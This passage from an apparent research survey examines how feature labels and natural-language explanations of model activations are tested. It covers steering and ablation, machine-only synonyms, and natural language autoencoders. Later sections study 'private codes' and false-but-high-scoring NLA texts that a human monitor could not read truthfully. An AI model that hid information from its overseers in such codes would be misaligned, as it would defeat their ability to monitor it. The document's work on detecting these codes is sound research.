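The researchers tested GPT-4's most confident labels. For the input side, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fit the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and only 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire fit the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence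 about a Wednesday music class but not on a mention of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

For the output side, they used a swap called an interchange intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers run it again, but give the neuron the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, a neuron $a$ passes if

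$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $b$ is the original input, $s$ is the other input, $z$ is the neuron's value on $s$, and $\tau$ picks out the part of the model's behaviour that depends on the concept.

Huang and colleagues swapped whole groups of neurons whose labels were similar, such as those for numbers, verbs or places. For each concept, they compared the neurons with the best-scoring labels to the same number of random neurons. The two groups had about the same effect on most tasks, and only the number neurons did better than random ones. Someone using the labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually have done as well by choosing at random.

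Another comparison suggests that knowing when a neuron fires can help predict what it does. When the researchers chose neurons whose recorded activations tracked the concept, the swaps had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the total effect. Recorded activations also show only when a neuron fires, so the labels seem to have failed largely because they described the activations badly. The comparison somewhat favours the recorded activations, since they came from the same inputs as the test. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label for one neuron could have failed.

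### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from activating passages with output labels, which are written from a feature's effects. They used about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. For one kind of output label, they multiplied the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. They then showed an explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For another kind, they amplified the feature on random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

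In their input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first set activates the feature more on average. In their output test, they amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

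Labels written from activating passages scored higher on the input test but lower on the output test than labels written from effects, often by large margins. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the labels from activating passages passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those from the final matrix. Transluce had selected its labels for high simulation scores, which measure how well a label predicts activations. Those labels had the highest pass rate on the input test, 89.8%, but scored lower than the effect-based labels on the output test.

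Labels that drew on both input and output evidence generally did best on both tests. We'd expect this if what makes a feature fire often differs from what the feature does, and a manual check of 100 Gemma features suggests that the two often differ. All 100 had an input label and an output label that passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one label was a broader version of the other, or the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together.

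Output labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning they never fire on the text researchers have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels and the tokens behind them to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried from Gemma's residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. The prompts activated only 9% of those they tried from another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so activating a feature this way may not reveal much about its usual role.

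### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues tried to measure how often one feature has a clear role on both sides. They also started with the final matrix, and used it to get a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction points to most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens $T$ that are on this list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

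For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that now ranks highest. They multiply its probability $p$ by a factor that depends on its rank $r$ among all $|V|$ tokens, and subtract the same quantity for the normal model:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\;\Big|_{\text{amplified}} - \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\;\Big|_{\text{normal}}$$

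The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its listed tokens were forms of "hair", and amplifying the feature by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose "hair was a mess".

Most of the 6,800 sampled features did not have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. This fits the results of *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), in which interventions aimed at a model's inputs had larger effects in early layers and those aimed at its outputs had larger effects in later ones.

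The input score doesn't measure how well a label predicts activations, though. A feature that fires on every contract date and promotes "hereby" would have an input score near zero, even though it's easy to describe when it fires. So the results show that features rarely promote the tokens they fire on, which is a narrower claim than that people can't infer a feature's effects from its inputs.

Output scores help researchers choose which features to steer. Arad and colleagues report that SAE steering works two to three times as well when researchers discard features with low output scores. That figure compares their filtered results with the published results for AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Their own rerun without the filter had already beaten the published results, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

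| Steering method on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter still improved the score by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing features only by how their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

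### Asking a model what it sees

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, label image features without using images that activate them. They give a vision-language model a plain white image, add one SAE feature to the activations of its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. They use the answer as the label.

They then tested mainly whether these labels predicted what activates the feature. An image generator drew pictures from each label, and the researchers measured how reliably the feature fired more on these pictures than on random photographs. For Gemma 3, the steering labels had an AUROC of 0.675 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.791 for labels written from the top activating images with the active regions highlighted. Steering with random vectors of the same size, or with directions taken from other features,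 did much worse than steering with the feature's own direction. So a feature's effect carries information about what activates it, though less than the activating images do.

Steering helped most when the activating images were misleading. One feature's top images showed birds perched on branches, and the ordinary label was about a bird. When the feature was steered on a white picture, which gave the model nothing else to describe, the model described thin, intertwining branches with berries. Giving the model both the activating images and the steered feature raised the AUROC to 0.838.

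### Predictions about steering

The studies so far mostly compare ways to write labels. The evidence is mixed on whether a label written from passages that activate a feature also predicts the effect of steering that feature.

The most favourable result comes from a self-driving model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits to the camera image that make the car stop. The researchers recorded which features changed most after each edit, then amplified those features. Amplifying them tended to change the braking in the expected direction. The test covered only the most responsive features, and braking is a much simpler output than text.

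Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b. Features whose inputs were easier to describe tended to have effects that were slightly harder to describe. The researchers used separate labels for the two scores, so the correlation describes the features and doesn't directly test whether a label for a feature's inputs predicts its effects.

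Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested such a prediction. A feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated it most. The label refers to statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while steering the feature at different strengths.

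| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from the label, but amplifying it reduced them too. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". A researcher who had tested only suppression would have concluded the label was correct.

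The Qwen result is less convincing because most of the amplified answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording. Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer example, in which the text stayed about as varied as normal. Suppressing a similar feature to −200 cut disclaimers from 97% to 61%, again as expected from the label, but it also made every answer speak as "we", which the label gave no reason to expect. Such switches may be rare, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent case. However, they note that the text had already broken down at many of the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

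The side effects of steering a feature may be easier to predict from measurements of the feature than from its label. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts them from measurements such as the feature's direction, the distribution of its activations and which other features fire alongside it. Using these predictions to choose features made steering cleaner on new text, although the kind of improvement varied by model.

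### How to earn a causal score cheaply

A label can do well on causal tests without explaining much, even though these tests are harder to pass than a detection test with random negatives. If amplifying the contract-date feature makes "hereby", "pursuant" and "thereof" more likely, a label that lists those three words will predict the effect of the next amplification very well, because it records the effect of the last one. Intervention scoring allows this, since the explainer sees which tokens the same intervention promoted on other passages. Arad and colleagues' main steering test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. The gains were smaller on AxBench, which avoids this problem.

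The list might be accurate and even useful for steering, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature to produce those words in real contracts. To find out, researchers can ablate the feature in leases where it fires naturally and see whether "hereby" becomes less likely. They should also ablate random features that are active in the same text, because removing almost anything may disturb the model a little.

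*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests features that seem to detect grammatical errors by setting them to zero. For comparison, the researchers separately zero an equal number of random features. They also require the ablation to affect ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones, which rules out features that matter for fluency in general.

Ablation can miss a feature's role if other features compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, some recipes kept their layout but filled up with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers across the test prompts, compared with none of 360 when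 they suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size. A reader could not have predicted this effect on recipes from the three labels.

Vague labels can also score well. If a judge only has to decide whether steered text fits a label, "unusual or expressive language" could fit the effects of thousands of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three-way choice prevents this, because the label would fit all three sets of texts about equally well and the judge would be right only a third of the time. But the other two sets come from random features, which can make the choice too easy. Given the label "legal language", a judge would probably pick the right set over texts about cooking and football, even if the feature specifically promotes dates in contracts. A harder test would use texts steered with neighbouring legal features, or ask the judge whether "legal language" or "dates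 in contracts" better describes the same text.

Finally, researchers can steer so strongly that the effect is obvious but the text is useless. At high strength, the "hair" feature makes the model write "hair" again and again. Like Paulo and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues guard against this by comparing features at matched strengths.

Matching steering strengths is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee readable text. The usual checks look for very short answers or a word repeated many times. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks detected no breakdown in text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal, so they added a measure of variety. They also steered with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. This reduced variety too, by about a third, so random steering is itself harmful and shows how much damage any change of that size would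 do.

A larger effect isn't better evidence either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying it from one run to another gives the desired answer. On movie reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as copying the entire state. That seems impossible, because the state includes the direction. But to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

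$$\text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest} \approx \text{effect of the whole}$$

If the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction within it has an effect of 3, the rest of the state must have an effect of about −2. The training had found a direction that the rest of the state normally counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. FADE's faithfulness score has a similar bias towards large effects because it keeps the most effective of several steering strengths.

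### One effect, several mechanisms

A label that passes these controls supports a claim about what the feature does under the interventions tested, on that kind of text and at those strengths. It doesn't show which of several possible mechanisms produced the effect. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) is unusually careful about these limits. It calls features "sufficient" if activating them improves reasoning in a language with little training data, "necessary" if suppressing them harms reasoning in a language with plenty, and "specific" if matched random features don't do the same. It notes that these results don't imply sufficiency or necessity in the logical sense.

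Even a complete set of single interventions can leave the mechanism open. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives a small example that we can apply to features. Suppose that $A_1$ fires on contract dates and helps to turn on $A_2$, which tracks deadlines, and that $Y$ means the model mentions a deadline. $C$ means that the text contains a contract date, and $U$ and $V$ are other conditions. All are true or false, and $\wedge$ means "and". In both of two possible networks,

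$$A_1 = C, \qquad A_2 = A_1 \wedge C \wedge V$$

but the networks produce the deadline differently:

$$\text{Network 1: } Y = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge C \wedge U \qquad\qquad \text{Network 2: } Y = A_2 \wedge C \wedge U$$

In Network 1 the date feature contributes directly to the output, and in Network 2 it works only through the deadline feature. Turning off either feature stops both networks from mentioning a deadline, and forcing either one on also affects both networks in the same way. Their outputs differ only if someone turns $A_1$ off and forces $A_2$ on at the same time. Network 1 then never mentions a deadline, while Network 2 still does whenever $C$ and $U$ hold, which is a quarter of the time if they are independent and each holds half the time. The predictions from a label could therefore be correct for every intervention on one feature even if the label describes the wrong network.

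This problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about directions. For small amounts of steering, adding a vector $v$ changes the output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength and $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activations. If $v_0$ is a direction to which the scores don't respond, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

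$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. Behaviour alone can't tell us which vector the model uses. In tests on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the measured trait. The algebra is more convincing than the experiment, because the results would also look alike if neither vector had much effect.

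An intervention can also activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. It shows in artificial examples that this can switch on hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models answered as before. The researchers then intervened to change, for example, whether a model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and switched off the planted pathways to see which successes depended on them. When they trained DAS on the altered models, the planted pathways produced most of the effect in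 81% to 100% of its successes on this pronoun task, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. Measuring how far an intervention had moved the activations from their nearest natural neighbours didn't identify these cases, and on the pronoun task the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the others.

A better check was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and see whether the intervention still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside those ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a test of subject–verb agreement, for one version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check doesn't reliably detect pathways in which every neuron stays within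 its usual range but the combination is unnatural, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out such pathways.

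## Whether the words mean to people what they do to machines

In most tests so far, a language model reads the explanation, and the score depends on what it does next. A good score therefore shows that the words had the right effect on a machine. People may read the same words differently, and researchers have found texts that work well on machines but mean something else, or very little, to a person.

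### A word that machines read as "brief"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only the numbers for the new word. In each training example, a question was followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and then by an answer of about one sentence. After training, the word reliably made Gemma answer in about a sentence.

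They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They test a suggestion by substituting it for the invented word and measuring whether it has the same effect, which they call plug-in evaluation. Gemma wrote 15.8 sentences on average when asked for "a lack answer", compared with 42.9 when the kind of answer wasn't specified. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which had not been trained on the invented word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

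Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" made its answers shorter, but nobody uses "lack" to mean "brief". People who have seen the results can still invent a connection, such as that a lack answer lacks sentences. The form of the request doesn't explain the effect, because asking for "a record answer" didn't shorten Gemma's answers at all. Ordinary words can also fail to have the effect people expect. When the researchers asked Gemma for "detailed" answers, it wrote slightly shorter ones than usual.

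The researchers repeated the procedure for seven kinds of answer, including long answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. They also collected longer descriptions, by asking Gemma a dozen open questions about each new word and having Gemini condense the replies into one instruction. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples that a text closes:

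$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{result with the text} - \text{normal result}}{\text{training examples} - \text{normal result}}$$

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 27.1 of a possible 41.7 sentences, or 65%.

| Text in the request | Average of seven | One-sentence answers | Flattery | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new word itself | 92% | 98% | 103% | 103% |
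| Long description | 83% | 98% | 100% | 127% |
| Best synonym | 39% | 86% | 33% | 24% |
| First synonym | 25% | 86% | 17% | 13% |

Long descriptions work nearly as well as the new words, and many of them make sense to a person. But the description that scored 127% is an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, and perhaps to refuse to engage. It scores very well because gibberish is a wrong answer, but that doesn't show that the new word makes Gemma write gibberish. Plug-in evaluation measures one property of the answers, which two texts can produce in different ways.

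Some of the odd synonyms may also partly reflect the word that training started from, instead of what the new word came to mean. For short answers, training started with the numbers for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the new word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For answers that overuse the word "like", training started with the numbers for "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The plug-in test is useful here because those last three synonyms closed at most 2% of the gap.

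"Lack" isn't a feature label, but it makes it more plausible that a phrase could work for a scorer and not for a lawyer. A system that searches for high-scoring labels could find such a phrase.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a more ambitious method, which produces paragraphs that only a machine has to interpret. Unlike a feature label, the text describes a model's whole activation at one token, which may combine many features.

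A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a text $z$ about it. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

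$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better copy.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

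$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1.

Neither formula requires $z$ to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text leading up to each activation and writes a summary of what a language model might be tracking there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

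The resulting texts are in English, but the two models could still be using English words as a code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the score doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. Shortening the texts to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, as expected, since it removes information.

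The texts still contain many false claims. An NLA given a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the texts for themes and check anything important by other means.

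NLA texts have helped people by suggesting ideas that they could check without trusting the NLA. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its NLA texts kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

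They also edited texts to steer the model. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA text at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

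$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\|R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the successful lines were strange.

The mouse result could simply mean that the added vector promotes the word "mouse", but a second experiment makes that less likely. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. Changing only "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, so that it described a penalty for even numbers, made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures one of the model's beliefs. However, the experiment was sensitive to small details, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

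Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the edited vector acts like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation holds a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This seems right, and it applies to most steering experiments.

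### An autoencoder that learned from false descriptions

The FVE could stay high even if the words meant something quite different to a person, and there is a short proof of this. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, imagines a rule $\sigma$ that rewrites every possible text as a different one, without ever giving two texts the same rewriting. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, the rebuilt activation is the same as before:

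$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

For example, the rule might swap "lease" with "recipe" and "landlord" with "cook" throughout. The FVE wouldn't change, but someone reading the texts would think that a model processing a lease was processing text about cooking. No score based only on the rebuilt activations can rule out such a swap.

The proof shows only what is possible, not what training actually produces. Denamganaï points to an experiment that comes close to the imagined case. In August 2026, researchers replicated Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and then repeated it with one change. For the warm start, they had Claude write false statements related to the passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

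The system that had learned from false descriptions was far behind after the warm start but had almost caught up by the end of training. A separate Claude model split the texts for 1,000 passages into claims and judged each claim against its passage. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, since nobody knows the full truth about the activation.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
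|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A system rebuilt activations nearly as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The ordinary system's result is almost as worrying, because its claims became less plausible as its score improved.

Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. A false claim that varies with the activation can be useful to the reconstructor, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

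One of the two explanations the researchers suggested for the high FVE is that a few true words account for most of it. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the last paragraph of an NLA text, which describes the final token, matters much more to the reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained a system on the last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

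The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about textile workshops and another about tax law, the reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which subject. The claims would then carry information without being true, much as in Denamganaï's rewriting rule. Both explanations could be partly right. Deleting the last paragraph from the false system's texts would help distinguish them, since the FVE should fall sharply if it comes from a few true words about the final token.

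If those true words are common, 0.7% may understate how much truth the texts contain, because a claim that quotes the last word correctly but gets everything else wrong could easily count as false. The experiment also used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. The claims made by Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details were judged plausible. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen system. Comparing FVEs across models is risky, but we'd want a measure of truth to rank the Opus system above the Qwen systems.

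### Three claims behind one score

People can take a high score to support three different claims: that the text lets a machine make good predictions, that it does this through its ordinary meaning, and that its ordinary meaning is true. "Lack" lets a machine predict the length of an answer, but not through its ordinary meaning. An NLA text that names the wrong king is false, but its ordinary meaning may still help the reconstructor by indicating that the passage is about a certain dynasty.

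Each claim needs its own controls.

| Claim | Control | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The text lets a machine predict | Swap in a text written for something else | The score barely falls |
| It works through its ordinary meaning | Paraphrase or translate it | The score collapses |
| | Use a scorer from another model family | The score collapses |
| | Ask people to make the same predictions | They do no better than without the text |
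| Its ordinary meaning is true | Delete or reverse single claims | The score barely changes, so it doesn't support them |
| | Have people check a sample of claims | Many are false |

Paraphrasing is easy and catches codes that depend on particular words or their order, but not codes that depend on the meaning of false claims. If "Portuguese fishing villages" has come to stand for Latin American textiles, then "coastal communities in Portugal" will probably work too, and so will a French translation. Anthropic's paraphrase tests are therefore good evidence only against codes that depend on wording.

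A scorer that never trained with the writer can catch the other kind. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on small models that read artificial stories and market scenes. Dingeto built each passage by filling in a template, so the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the NLA developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depends on. One code used a detail that came later in the passage than the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

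To find the codes, Dingeto changes one claim $c$ in a text $z$ and measures how much the reconstruction score $r$ drops:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim is "grounded" if the drop is larger than a set threshold. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the coded claims were grounded, compared with only 8% to 23% with a reconstructor trained separately. True claims stayed grounded with both, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall.

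Denamganaï made a similar swap with the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using each one's reconstructor on the other's texts to distinguish a true account of a conversation from altered ones. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well on Qwen's texts as Qwen's own did, so Qwen's texts showed no sign of a private code. On Gemma's texts, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, but worse than Qwen's when Denamganaï paraphrased it. The two halves of Gemma's NLA may share some conventions that other reconstructors miss, but the evidence is mixed.

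Testing a word on another model, even an independent one, can't settle whether people understand it the same way. "Lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini. Those models come from the same company, so a model from elsewhere would be a better test, but language models learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same odd associations. The direct test is to give people the text and ask them to use it before they see any examples that make the connection look obvious. For "lack", it would be enough to ask a few dozen people what kind of answer the request calls for. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of which synonyms were strange. Their judgment is hard to dispute for "lack" but easier to dispute for "precise", which closed 48% of the gap for short answers.

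### Checking whether the text is true

To see which parts of a text the score supports, Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims from the public Qwen NLA, one at a time. The texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on a text's general subject and very little on its details.

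The 2% is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that do matter. In a related check where the activation was known to contain a topic, Dingeto's method recovered it only 28% of the time. The activation may also lack many of the details. Simple classifiers trained on it were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as they were at recovering the general subject. A verbalizer that has to write a long explanation from an activation without such details will probably invent some.

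A claim can affect the score without being true, as the private codes show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but also that deleting false claims close to the subject hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that we'd expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right region of activation space and true claims are the closest on average. The differences were also noisy, so a deletion test can't show whether any single claim is true.

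Denamganaï tested truth more directly, by having Qwen read 96 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each one, a language model wrote short true accounts and then altered one or two details to make up to eight false ones, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". A second model had to pick the true account after reading the NLA text. The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half. Some line-ups give themselves away, so Denamganaï repeated the test with texts from other conversations and calculated how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right text closes:

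$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with the wrong text}}{1 - \text{score with the wrong text}}$$

With Qwen's NLA texts, the judge scored 0.615, against 0.563 with the wrong texts, which is 12% of the possible improvement. Gemma's texts gave about 25%, and reading the conversation itself gave almost 100%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge with Qwen's texts scored 0.857. NLA texts therefore indicate fairly well which conversation the model was processing, but they convey the details poorly.

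The comparison with the full conversation is a little unfair, because Denamganaï kept only the false accounts that a model reading the conversation had rejected. The texts also come from a single activation near the end of each conversation. A classifier reading that activation directly gained only 17%, so some of the missing details were probably hard to recover from it. The test also doesn't distinguish leaving a detail out from getting it wrong, which is a worse fault.

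Claims about what a model is doing are harder to check than claims about what it has read. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text that describes a state both as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about apologies may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score. Anthropic's deletion tests covered only claims about the input, so they provide no evidence on claims about what the model is doing.

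Denamganaï tested one such case. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A simple classifier could partly detect this from the activation just before the answer. The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and a judge reading them could recover very little about its effect. The activation therefore held information about the hint's effect that the NLA texts mostly left out, though the test covered only one kind of hint task and one position in the text.

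Language models did most of the checking in these studies, so people should at least check a sample of their verdicts. A small sample is enough to catch a serious problem. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen claims and finds 12 true, the real share is probably between 14% and 37%. A sample that size would distinguish Anthropic's 24% for details from its 64% for themes, but not from its 28% for named entities. To check claims about the model's own processing, the person would need an experiment, because the input alone isn't enough to verify them.

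Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let NLAs use activations from several layers and positions, and report that their changes reduce the number of false claims. They also found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make some scores worse. Developers who keep training until the FVE stops rising may therefore end up with a less useful system.

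### Writing examples instead of descriptions

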